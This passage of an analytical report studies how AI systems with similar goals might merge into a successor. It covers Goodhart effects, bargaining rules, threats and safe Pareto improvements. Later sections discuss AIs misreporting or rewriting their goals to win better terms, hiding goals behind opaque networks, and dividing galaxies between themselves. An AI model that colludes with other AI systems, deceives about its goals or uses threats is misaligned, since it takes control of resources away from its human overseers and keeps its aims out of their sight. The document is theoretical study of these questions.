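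Carlsmith borrows an illustration of how this might look from Scott Alexander. Most moral systems agree that people should give to charity and not rob the poor, because everyday cases like these shaped all of them. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend covering the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious ethic might have people spend their lives singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

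Carlsmith admits that the argument isn't airtight, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation would break down. In the greenhouse example, the correlation never breaks down, even if the heater can reach a thousand degrees, because each system's favourite temperature stays near 20°C.

### Thin tails and thick tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a partial answer. In its model, a measure equals the true goal plus a random discrepancy, which in most of the results is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens to the goal as someone picks options that score higher and higher on the measure. In a handshake, A's utility can be treated as the goal and B's as the measure.

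How much each side loses depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), large discrepancies are very rare, and optimising the measure remains useful for the goal. In a calculation for this report, the two utilities have a correlation of 0.9 and B chooses the best of many options. A then gets on average 90% of the improvement it would have got by choosing for itself, however many options B searches. An equally weighted merger halves the discrepancy, which raises A's share to about 97%.

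If the discrepancy follows a power law, extreme values are much more common. When the discrepancy's tail is also thicker than the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so further optimisation does harm. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

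This happens because an option with an enormous score on B's utility almost certainly owes that score to the discrepancy. If A's utility can only range from 0 to 1, it hardly affects which options score in the thousands, so A should expect an option that is about average by its own utility, much as in Carlsmith's argument. Merging doesn't fix this, because halving a power-law discrepancy leaves a power law with an equally thick tail. The merged system has to search harder before this happens, but with enough search it also chooses an option that is about average for A.

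A high correlation between two goals is weak evidence that they are close in the sense that matters for a merger. With a correlation of 0.9, A could lose a tenth of its possible gains or nearly all of them. The independence assumption may also not hold for real goals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case without it in which optimising the measure does unlimited harm to the goal, even though the average discrepancy is zero.

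The loss also depends on the amount of optimisation. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post about the claim that a slightly wrong goal leads to extinction, distinguishes two readings that people often confuse. The first is that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation. The second is that a single level is dangerous for all of them. For two sibling systems, the first reading might be true but matter little if their goals diverge only at a level of power that neither ever reaches.

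### When a merger prevents the disaster

The forum post on unlimited optimisation summarises *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a longer paper by the same team (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). The paper models researchers who, before releasing an AI, can only check that its goal is close to the human one. It looks for goals that pass this check but lead to catastrophe under enough optimisation.

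In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. People prefer that both trains go straight, and the trains crash if both turn. The AI's utility function matches the human one in three of the four states, but gives the crash the highest score. The first two columns of numbers in the table come from the paper, and the last is this report's calculation of what an equally weighted merger of the two goals would score.

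| Switches | Human value | AI's value | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

On its own, the AI would crash the trains. The merged system sends both trains straight on, so the human side loses nothing and the AI loses only 0.1. The merged system would choose the crash only if the human goal's weight fell below 0.1. Although these losses are small, the ε guarantee is useless here because the two goals differ by a full point on one outcome.

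Cross and colleagues extend the result to worlds with continuously many states. However small the permitted error, and however rarely the two goals may differ by more than that, some catastrophic goal passes the check. The proof takes the human utility function and adds a spike at the worst state, so thin that tests would almost never land on it. An equally weighted merger would usually avoid this catastrophe too. The merged score at the spike is about 0.5, because the second goal rates that state at 1 and the human goal rates it at 0. The merged score at the state humans rate highest is close to 1, provided the second goal also rates that state nearly as high as its spike.

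The railway and three-option examples differ in how good the best shared outcome is. Sending both trains straight is worth 0.9 to an AI whose maximum is 1, while the ordinary option is worth only 10 to systems that could each have 100. So two AIs can value some outcomes very differently and still lose little by merging their goals, as long as there is an alternative that is good enough for both.

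The paper's remaining result concerns goals that value the same things in different proportions. The example is a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some goals that increase with both would still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely. How much each side loses in a merger depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible. Suppose, as an illustration for this report, that A values satisfaction twice as much as meals, and B does the reverse. If the possible combinations form a quarter circle, A gets 80% of its best result when B decides alone, 90% on average from a fair lottery, and 95% from an equally weighted merger. If they form a straight line, so that each extra unit of satisfaction means one fewer unit of meals, A gets 50% when B decides alone and 75% on average from the lottery, and a merger can't improve on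 the lottery for both sides.

Now suppose A values satisfaction only 1% more than meals, and B values meals 1% more than satisfaction. On the straight line, A would still serve no meals and B would still satisfy nobody, but by each system's values the other's choice is only about 1% worse than its own. Two goals can therefore lead to completely different worlds with little loss to either side, so evidence that optimisation drives similar goals towards different outcomes is not by itself evidence of fragility.

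Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call the spike construction unnatural. Estimating that likelihood would require assuming something about which goals training tends to produce. The obvious assumption is that simpler goals are more likely, but it can give almost any estimate, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

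### Would training produce such errors?

AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that a slight difference in values would cause a large loss. Carlsmith credits her with the point that Yudkowsky's examples involve a special kind of slight difference, in which an entire ingredient of value is missing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares values to faces. Human faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But image models trained on photographs of people don't usually leave out the nose. They make small errors across the whole picture, and the results still pass as faces.

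Her critics reply that producing a typical face is not the same as producing the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get noisy patterns that people can't recognise. A system that maximises a merged utility function is also searching for an extreme, so the objection is strong against the mergers described so far, but weaker if advanced AI systems don't maximise anything that hard.

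The parties could also restrain their successor. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, systems that choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. A restrained successor would be more likely to stay among outcomes on which the parties agree, but restraint can leave both sides worse off. In the three-option example, a successor that kept to familiar outcomes would give each side 10, while a coin toss between the extremes would be worth 50 to each.

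In an earlier post, Grace also doubted the fragility argument because it assumes an AI's first values will govern the world forever, with no chance to correct them. This is a fair objection to many stories about AI, but a value handshake comes close to meeting the assumption. If both parties transfer all their resources to a successor with a fixed goal, neither can correct it later.

Her case may be stronger when the two systems share an origin. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases a recent form of the pessimistic argument, from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that knowing how a mind was trained tells us little about what it will want in unfamiliar conditions. That gives people reason to worry about AI systems, but it gives two copies of one system less reason to worry about each other, because both have whatever strange preferences the training produced.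 Only further training could make the copies' preferences diverge, and how far it does so has to be measured.

### Before and after reflection

So far each system has had a settled utility function. Real systems might start out with messier motives and only later work out what they want overall. Similar systems might drift apart as they reflect on their motives. Separately, settled goals that differ slightly might have very different best outcomes. Neither implies the other. Two similar systems could arrive at exactly the same goal, and then it wouldn't matter whether a slightly different goal would have a very different best outcome. They could also arrive at somewhat different goals and still be quite happy with each other's worlds, as in the greenhouse example.

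Carlsmith quotes Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, and that their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who expects little convergence because failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a utility function. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too, and he asks why reflection should make AI systems' goals diverge but not people's. He calls the hope that people would converge an empirical claim that nobody has yet defended.

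This makes the timing of a merger important. If two siblings reflect separately and then negotiate, they may find that their goals are now far apart. If they merge first, a single system does the reflecting, so their goals can't diverge, though neither knows what goals the merged system will end up with. Merging early resembles Armstrong's advice to fix the weights before knowing which choices will come up. It is attractive if each side thinks its own reflection is as unpredictable as its sibling's. A system that trusted only its own judgement would prefer to reflect before merging.

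### The kind of similarity that makes compromise cheap

The railway and the greenhouse point to a condition that is weaker than closeness on every outcome. Suppose the parties can find one reachable outcome, *s*, that falls short of A's best by at most a small amount δ, and short of B's best by at most δ as well. The merged system's choice scores at least as high as *s* on the weighted sum. So at that choice,

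*w* × (A's loss) + (1 − *w*) × (B's loss) ≤ δ.

Neither loss can be negative, so A loses at most δ/*w* and B at most δ/(1 − *w*). With equal weights, neither loses more than 2δ.

In the greenhouse, 20.5°C is within 0.0025 of both ideals, so each side loses at most 0.005. This limit is much closer to the actual loss than the 0.19 from the ε formula. On the railway, sending both trains straight falls short by at most 0.1, so each side loses at most 0.2. In the three-option example, the best shared outcome falls short by 90, so the formula gives no useful limit.

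Any two goals that stay within ε of each other everywhere meet this condition, because A's favourite outcome, scored by B's goal, is then within 2ε of B's best. Goals that correlate well, agree in almost every test, or have the same ingredients may still fail it. Goals with nothing in common can also meet it. For example, a system that wants to preserve the oceans and a system that wants telescopes on the Moon could merge with very little loss to either.

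The condition is also easier to check than ε, since the parties need to find only one good plan instead of comparing their ratings of every possible world. But they also need to know how good each side's best outcome could be, including outcomes nobody has discovered yet. If A later finds a way to get ten times as much of what it wants, a plan that was once nearly ideal for A becomes a poor one. This can happen if more resources would always further A's goal, but not if the goal is already almost fully satisfied.

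## Who decides how much weight each side's goal gets?

The parties to a merger have to bargain over the weights, because no outside authority sets them. In the greenhouse, where system A wants 20°C and system B wants 21°C, every temperature between the two is on the Pareto frontier, and each corresponds to a different weight. Suppose that without a deal the systems would compete for the heater, that A would win with probability 0.6, and that competing would lower each side's utility by 0.001. (All the greenhouse figures in this section are this report's own calculations.) A then expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.995 from the contest, and B expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.993. Both prefer any temperature from about 20.16°C to 20.71°C to the contest.

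That leaves more than half a degree to argue about. If B insists on 20.7°C, A can only accept or go without a deal, but A could just as well insist on 20.2°C. Tomasik notes the same problem in his example of ecologists and animal welfarists, where one side can't do better than accept whatever division the other has demanded. The parties need a further rule to choose between the possible divisions.

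### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). For each possible deal, it measures how much each side would gain over the disagreement point, which here is 0.995 for A and 0.993 for B. It then selects the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

The product follows from four conditions. The deal must be on the Pareto frontier. If the parties' positions are identical, they must gain equally. Changing the units or zero point of one side's utility function must not change the deal. Removing options the parties didn't choose must not change it either, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

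To see why these lead to the product, take the deal with the largest product and change the units so that disagreement is worth 0 to each side and this deal is worth 1 to each. Every attainable deal then lies in the triangle of gains that add up to at most 2. If one lay outside it, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest attainable product. If the whole triangle were attainable, the parties' positions would be identical, so the solution would be the efficient deal with equal gains, (1, 1). Removing the parts of the triangle that aren't attainable takes away only unchosen options, so (1, 1) is still the solution. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived a solution by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts separately.

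In the greenhouse, *x* is again the number of degrees above 20°C, divided by ten. A gains 0.005 − *x*² and B gains 0.007 − (0.1 − *x*)². The product of these gains is largest at *x* ≈ 0.044, or 20.44°C, where A gains about 0.0031 and B about 0.0039.

Any point on the frontier has a matching weight, and for Nash's solution the weight has a simple form. At the largest product, a small change in the temperature that raises one side's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. A weighted sum is balanced at that same point if each side's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain, so

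*w* = (B's gain) / (A's gain + B's gain)

which here is about 0.56. A gets the larger weight because it has less to gain from a deal. The formula also removes the trouble with units. If A doubles all its numbers, its gain doubles and its weight relative to B's halves, so the merged system behaves exactly as before.

### Weights in proportion to strength

A simpler rule would give A a weight of 0.6, its chance of winning. Tomasik proposes something similar, writing that the compromise should be divided according to the odds of victory, and adds with some regret that "might makes right". In the greenhouse example, the rule gives 20.40°C and leaves each side 0.0034 better off than the contest would. The gains in this example are equal at any odds, as long as the contest itself takes the same amount of utility from each side.

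If a merger weights each side's goal by its strength, the weaker side may do better to refuse. In Tomasik's example with uneven odds, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists have 20%. If the welfarists get *v* out of 100 from a compromise, the ecologists get 100 − *v*²/100. Tomasik finds that Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.6 on the ecologists' goal. A weight of 0.8, matching the ecologists' odds, would give the welfarists only 12.5, less than the 20 they could expect from fighting.

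Weighting goals by strength also ignores what each side can offer. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, which suggests a 2:1 split. If someone finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples, the staple maximiser can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Nash's rule accounts for such offers because they change the set of possible deals.

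If the weights reflect each side's strength, they depend on when that strength is measured. Tomasik compares a movement that expects to grow with a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that. An AI system that expects to become stronger has a similar reason to delay a merger, but it could also be wrong about its prospects.

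When the goals are very close, though, strength hardly matters under Nash's rule. Suppose the ideals are only a tenth of a degree apart and the contest would still lower each side's payoff by 0.001. Almost all of either side's gain from a deal then comes from avoiding that loss, which is the same for both, so A's weight falls to about 0.505. Even if A would win nine contests out of ten, its weight would be only about 0.52.

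### Other rules and who would prefer them

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution. They replace the independence condition with the requirement, roughly, that a party shouldn't end up worse off because its opportunities improve. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal the other would still accept. In the greenhouse, that fraction is about 64%, and the resulting weight, 0.555, is almost the same as Nash's 0.559.

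The two rules can differ more than that. In an example invented for this report, disagreement is worth 0 to each side, and the attainable outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10), (8, 8) and lotteries between them. Both rules choose (8, 8). If a discovery then adds (10, 7), Nash's rule chooses it because the product of the two values is 70 rather than 64, and the second party loses a point although every old option is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still chooses (8, 8), since each side's best possible result is still 10. A party that expects such discoveries to favour the other side would prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But it would have to foresee them before the merger, because a successor already built with equal weights would move to (10, 7) whichever rule had produced those weights.

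Other methods ignore the disagreement point. They put both utility functions on a common scale and then weight them equally. Tomasik's scale, for example, gives each side 0 for losing the struggle and 100 for winning it. In the greenhouse, equal weights on that scale give 20.50°C. The parties could instead match the distance between each function's worst and best outcomes. A rates 30°C at 0 and B rates it at 0.19, so they would have to stretch B's smaller range, which reduces A's weight to 0.45. Matching the standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are), with every temperature from 20°C to 30°C counted equally, also gives A a weight of about 0.45.

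If the heater's maximum were 21°C, both methods would give 0.5. The weight therefore depends on temperatures that neither system would choose, and B has a reason to insist on counting them.

| Rule | Weight on A's goal | Temperature | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to strength | 0.60 | 20.40°C | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| Nash | 0.56 | 20.44°C | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.56 | 20.44°C | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |
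| Equal weights on Tomasik's scale | 0.50 | 20.50°C | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |
| Equal weights after matching ranges | 0.45 | 20.55°C | 0.0019 | 0.0050 |

A prefers the rule at the top of the table, and B prefers the one at the bottom. Moving from A's preferred rule to B's reduces A's gain by more than two-fifths, but that is only about 0.0015. With ideals a tenth of a degree apart, the difference would be about 0.00001, less than 1% of what A gains from having any deal at all. If arguing takes any time or resources, siblings that close should accept whichever rule the other proposes first.

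### When each side arrives with its own rule

That advice assumes the systems can change their rule. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied systems that can't, because different developers trained them separately to pursue different ideas of a fair result.

Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach they get 4 and 1, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worse. A fair coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, gives the largest product of gains and is therefore Nash's solution. All three options follow from reasonable principles, but two players who follow different principles can both end up with nothing.

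Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents on repeated versions of this game and on a game where a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. In the grid game, taking shared coins together gives the largest total but favours one player, so a fairness-minded agent lets the other player take some coins alone. For comparison, they used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate. Some agents learned by anticipating how their moves would change the other's learning. Others tried to maximise an explicit measure of the common good and punished partners who departed from it.

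Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in the two comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together when both partners pursued the same measure of the common good, and much worse when their measures differed. In the grid game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner.

As a remedy, the researchers gave each agent a list of acceptable measures. When an agent noticed that its partner was using a different measure, it picked again from its list instead of punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only if the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two measures will end up using its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one, so flexibility can be exploited. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental.

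The agents were small and knew each other's payoffs exactly, so the results are weak evidence of how often advanced systems would fail. But they show that the loss from incompatible rules can be much larger than the difference between the rules. In the greenhouse with ideals a tenth of a degree apart, A would lose its whole gain of about 0.001 in a disagreement over 0.00001.

Common lineage should help, since copies of a model start with the same idea of fairness, but further training may change that idea even if it leaves their goals intact. A forum post, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, uses the ultimatum game to argue that a utility function leaves out an agent's sense of fairness. In that game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Many splits are efficient, and according to the post, real people choose among them by their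 sense of fairness. A commenter objects that anyone who values fairness could include it in the utility function, and that a selfish agent would only imitate fairness to avoid a refusal. Whoever is right, two merging systems could rate every state of the world almost alike and still disagree about which offers to refuse.

If the siblings are equally strong as well as similar, most of the difficulty of choosing weights disappears. Stastny and colleagues point out that when two parties' positions are symmetric, every impartial rule gives the same even-handed solution. In the greenhouse example with even odds, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and strength rules all give each side a weight of 0.5.

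### Threats

Nash's rule gives more weight to a side that can make disagreement worse for the other. If A could make B lose an extra 0.003 in the contest without losing anything more itself, B would have more to gain from a deal, so B's weight would fall and A's would rise from 0.56 to 0.63.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a good future through trade, describes threats as a serious danger to such bargains. In its example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Bob will probably regret that Alice exists whether or not he gives in. If she carries out the threat, the damage may outweigh a great deal of good, especially on views that count bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Even if nobody carries out a threat,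 people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to people who make them. The essay also expresses doubt that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Siblings have some protection against threats, because A can't hurt B badly without hurting itself about as much. If A threatened to set the greenhouse to 30°C, carrying out the threat would lower B's rating of the outcome by 0.81 and A's own by 1. More generally, suppose the two systems' ratings of every outcome differ by at most a small ε. If carrying out a threat would lower B's rating by *L*, it must lower A's by at least *L* − 2ε, because A's ratings of the outcomes with and without the threat carried out are each within ε of B's.

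Unfortunately, anyone looking for a good threat will search for the exceptions, the outcomes that B hates and A doesn't mind. One such outcome is enough, however well the goals match elsewhere. An outcome that is good for both systems makes compromise easy, but it doesn't protect B from threats. For example, a system that wants telescopes on the Moon can easily compromise with one that wants to preserve the oceans, but it can also threaten to poison the oceans without setting back its own goal.

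Suppose A can threaten an action that would lower B's utility by 1 and leave A's unchanged. Under Nash's rule, A's weight rises to about 0.995, and the greenhouse ends up almost exactly at 20°C. B loses just under 0.01 compared with its ideal. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B loses 1, over a hundred times as much. Close goals therefore limit how much B can lose in the merger by giving in to a threat, but they limit the damage from a threat that is carried out only if A and B also value the threatened outcome similarly.

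### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties would benefit from a way to make failed threats less destructive without first agreeing who would have won. Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, are one such method. The parties commit in advance to replace a dangerous game with one that has the same strategic structure but better results however they play it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate it with a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, with disaster if both dare. In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for it.

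| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices together. Then they do whatever the agreement specifies for that pair of words. For example, if only player 1 wrote "dare", player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 gives 3 of its 8 to player 2. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which changes only the units and zero point, so each player should write whatever it would have done in the original game. The agreement leaves both at least as well off in every case, even if each is convinced that the other would have backed down.

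The players couldn't get this result just by making the crash less harmful, because daring would then be more attractive and both might dare more often. For the same reason, two AI systems can't agree to make all their threats harmless and expect the bargaining to go on as before.

Later work varies how the parties commit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, each party chooses a program to play for it. When the programs' default choices would lead to a wasteful result, a "renegotiation" step replaces it with one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), also by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studies commitments that others can verify afterwards.

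Some games have no safe improvement. In an ordinary symmetric version of Chicken, every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total payoff, so even payments between the players can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outside party a contract that pays out if the players do badly, but two systems with nobody else left to trade with would have no buyer. Siblings may also have little to offer each other as payment, because if both would use a tonne of ore in nearly the same way, handing it over changes little for either.

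In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make choosing between them harder. A game often has several safe improvements, some better for one player and some for the other, and payments give the players another thing to divide. The players then have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. If they fail to agree, they play the original game, so any of the improvements is better than none.

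### Lying about the goal, and making the lie true

All of these rules require knowing what each side wants. Under Nash's rule, a system gains nothing by doubling all its reported utilities, but it can gain by lying about its ideal temperature. If B really wants 21°C but claims to want 22°C, the rule moves the greenhouse from 20.44°C to about 20.87°C.

A merged system with fixed equal weights is even easier to exploit, because it sets the temperature halfway between the two reported ideals. B can get exactly 21°C by claiming 22°C. Close goals limit how much B can gain by lying, but they don't prevent larger losses if B misjudges the lie. If B expects A to exaggerate too and claims 26°C to compensate, but A reports honestly, the greenhouse goes to 23°C. A then loses 0.09 and B loses 0.04, although either would have lost at most 0.01 by accepting the other's ideal.

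In the forum debate about Alice and Bob's cake, critics of weighted sums warned that the parties might lie about their goals. A defender answered by proposing secure joint construction, in which each party would let the other watch while it was rebuilt from known code, so neither could hide its goal.

The critics replied that watching helps only if the goal can be read from the code, which isn't possible with an opaque neural network. They also pointed out that a party could make its lie true. Alice might say that she gets very angry without cake, then have herself rebuilt so that she does. She would then pass the inspection and get more cake.

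In the greenhouse, B would lose little from such a change. Once the merger goes through, the successor does all the work, so it no longer matters that B has rewritten itself to want 22°C. By B's original goal, the change would be a loss only if the deal fell through and the rewritten B won the contest. That is a loss of 0.01 with probability 0.4, or 0.004 on average.

The defender conceded the danger and proposed to ignore current goals, even correctly observed ones. The parties should instead use records of how each AI was trained to work out what it originally wanted, which the defender thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess well. The critics doubted this, because an equally intelligent rival would be just as good at hiding its goal. The rival's behaviour when it was less capable might be informative, but it would be hard to tell a sincere change of mind from better concealment.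 They also argued that the parties don't need the joint construction if they can discover each other's real goals, and that it doesn't stop the lie if they can't. Another participant suggested that AIs might develop a way to open their internals to each other on condition that both do so. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly leaving some of each other's spies alone, so that the spies could report that no attack was under way.

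The dilemma is overstated, since a party that knows its rival's true goal may still need to build the successor jointly to ensure that the rival keeps the deal. But it correctly separates setting fair weights from checking what the successor will do with them. Records of the past can help with the first task, while supervised construction can only help with the second.

Systems of common lineage are unusually well placed to use such records. They can both study their shared parent model, and if the developers kept the data from each system's further training, they can also compare how they were trained after they split. They could agree to calculate the weights from their goals as of a date before either had considered merging. B would then gain nothing by having changed its goals last week to win a better deal, but a sincere change since that date wouldn't count either.

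## What changes when the goals always want more resources?

Each system in the greenhouse has an ideal temperature, and a bigger greenhouse wouldn't bring it any closer to that ideal. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such stopping point, because it could always use more metal. This difference affects how much two systems can gain from merging, and also which of their goals ends up controlling the merged system. (Except where the text names a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

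### Linear, satiable and unbounded goals

A goal is linear in resources if each added unit is worth as much as the last, so that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one. It is satiable if a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies it. It is unbounded if its utility has no ceiling. Linear goals are unbounded, but so are some nonlinear ones. For example, a system that values *N* paperclips at √*N* gains less from each extra paperclip, but its utility still grows without limit.

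A goal with a ceiling can still be insatiable in practice. Suppose a system values *N* galaxies at *N* / (*N* + *K*), which can approach 1 but never reach it. If *K* is 1/99, the first galaxy takes the system 99% of the way to its ceiling. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a nearly ideal future, estimates that our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If *K* is a trillion, even all of those galaxies would leave the system far below its ceiling. Half of them would give it 50.5% of the value of all of them, so it would behave almost like a linear system. Forethought makes the same point about moral views that put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. Humanity can change only a tiny part of that total, and value is nearly linear over such a small range.

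### When one side is easily satisfied

Suppose A gets 99% of its maximum utility from one galaxy, while B's utility grows linearly with resources. If A takes one galaxy and B takes the rest, A gets that 99% and B loses one part in 20 billion of the utility it would get from having them all.

A merged system would treat A even better. If each party rates complete control at 1 and the merged system gives their goals equal weight, it sets aside about 14,200 galaxies for A, and each party loses less than 0.0001% of the value of complete control. Reducing A's weight to 1% cuts its share to about 1,400 galaxies but still leaves A with more than 99.999% of that value, so the parties have little need to argue about the weights.

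Forethought gives a similar example in *Convergence and Compromise*. One group wants a happy, free society on a familiar scale, and the other wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy it can reach, both get nearly the best future they could imagine, even if one group is much smaller than the other.

But this works only if the easily satisfied side doesn't care what happens elsewhere. Forethought describes moral views that count good and bad things separately and cap the value of the good at a low level. On one such view, a single star system's worth of bad things among 10²² stars is enough to cancel more than half of the best achievable value. If A's goal works like that, A won't be satisfied with one galaxy of its own unless B also keeps the other galaxies almost perfectly free of whatever A objects to.

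Two satiable siblings with no such objections have even less to negotiate, because there are far more galaxies than either can use. They need a border and perhaps a way to guard it, but not a common goal.

### Two linear goals

Suppose A and B are both linear and the available resources total 1 unit. Each system assigns a value of 1 to a world devoted entirely to its own favourite use, and a value of *s* to a world devoted entirely to the other's favourite use.

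If A and B divide the resources equally, A gets ½ × 1 from its own half and ½ × *s* from B's half, a total of (1 + *s*)/2. B gets the same. A merged system could do better for both only with a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both goals. If each side rates a world full of the hybrid at *h*, merging beats dividing only if *h* is greater than (1 + *s*)/2. Since *h* can't be more than 1, neither side can gain more than (1 − *s*)/2 from merging.

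| Value of the other side's favourite use, *s* | Value of an equal division | Most that a hybrid could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a merger, each side gets 95% of its best result at *s* = 0.9 but only half at *s* = 0, where a perfect hybrid would double each side's result.

A merged system with equal weights would find such a hybrid without special instructions. Filling the world with either side's favourite gives a weighted sum of (1 + *s*)/2, so the system chooses the hybrid exactly when it beats division. If no hybrid does, the frontier is flat and the system faces the problem of Alice and Bob's cake.

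Even a small fraction of all resources can be a large amount. If *s* is 0.999, a hybrid can add at most 0.0005, but 0.0005 of 20 billion galaxies is 10 million galaxies. A gain that large would justify a very long negotiation, but it would not justify guarding if the guarding permanently used 0.001 of all resources.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests also measuring the gain from a trade by the extra resources a side would need to do equally well without it. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and a hybrid is worth 0.975. The hybrid adds only 0.025 compared with equal division, but to reach 0.975 by taking resources from B, A would have to control 75% of all resources instead of 50%. When two goals are this close, taking resources from the other side adds very little utility for the amount taken, so a good hybrid can benefit a side as much as a large increase in its share.

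### Is there a good hybrid?

As in the greenhouse, whether two parties with similar goals should compromise or divide depends on the shape of the peak around each side's ideal. If the peaks are rounded and *s* is 0.9, a design halfway between the two ideals is worth 0.975 to each side, which beats the 0.95 from dividing. If value falls in a straight line, the halfway design is worth 0.95, the same as dividing. If the peaks are sharp spikes, the halfway design can be nearly worthless to both, and the parties should divide.

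In an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect something like the spikes. They argue that mutual gains from trade are especially unlikely between views that are linear and don't discount the future, meaning that they care as much about later events as about earlier ones. Such a view values each region of space and time separately, so it has some favourite arrangement of matter that gives the most value for the resources used. For that view, the best future repeats the arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that it might be as large as a planet, or as small as a moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If each view's favourite is highly particular, a compromise design is unlikely to do much better for either view than keeping its own share of the resources.

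Forethought argues for such favourites partly by analogy. It expects the value of different uses of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, as with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations. It also cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

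People's memories of their best moments are weak evidence about an AI's goals. The argument also has a gap when goals are similar. Fat tails imply that most arrangements of matter are poor by a given standard, but the same few arrangements may be excellent by two similar standards. Almost every way of arranging a tonne of glass and steel makes a useless greenhouse, but a working greenhouse held at 20.5°C suits both A and B.

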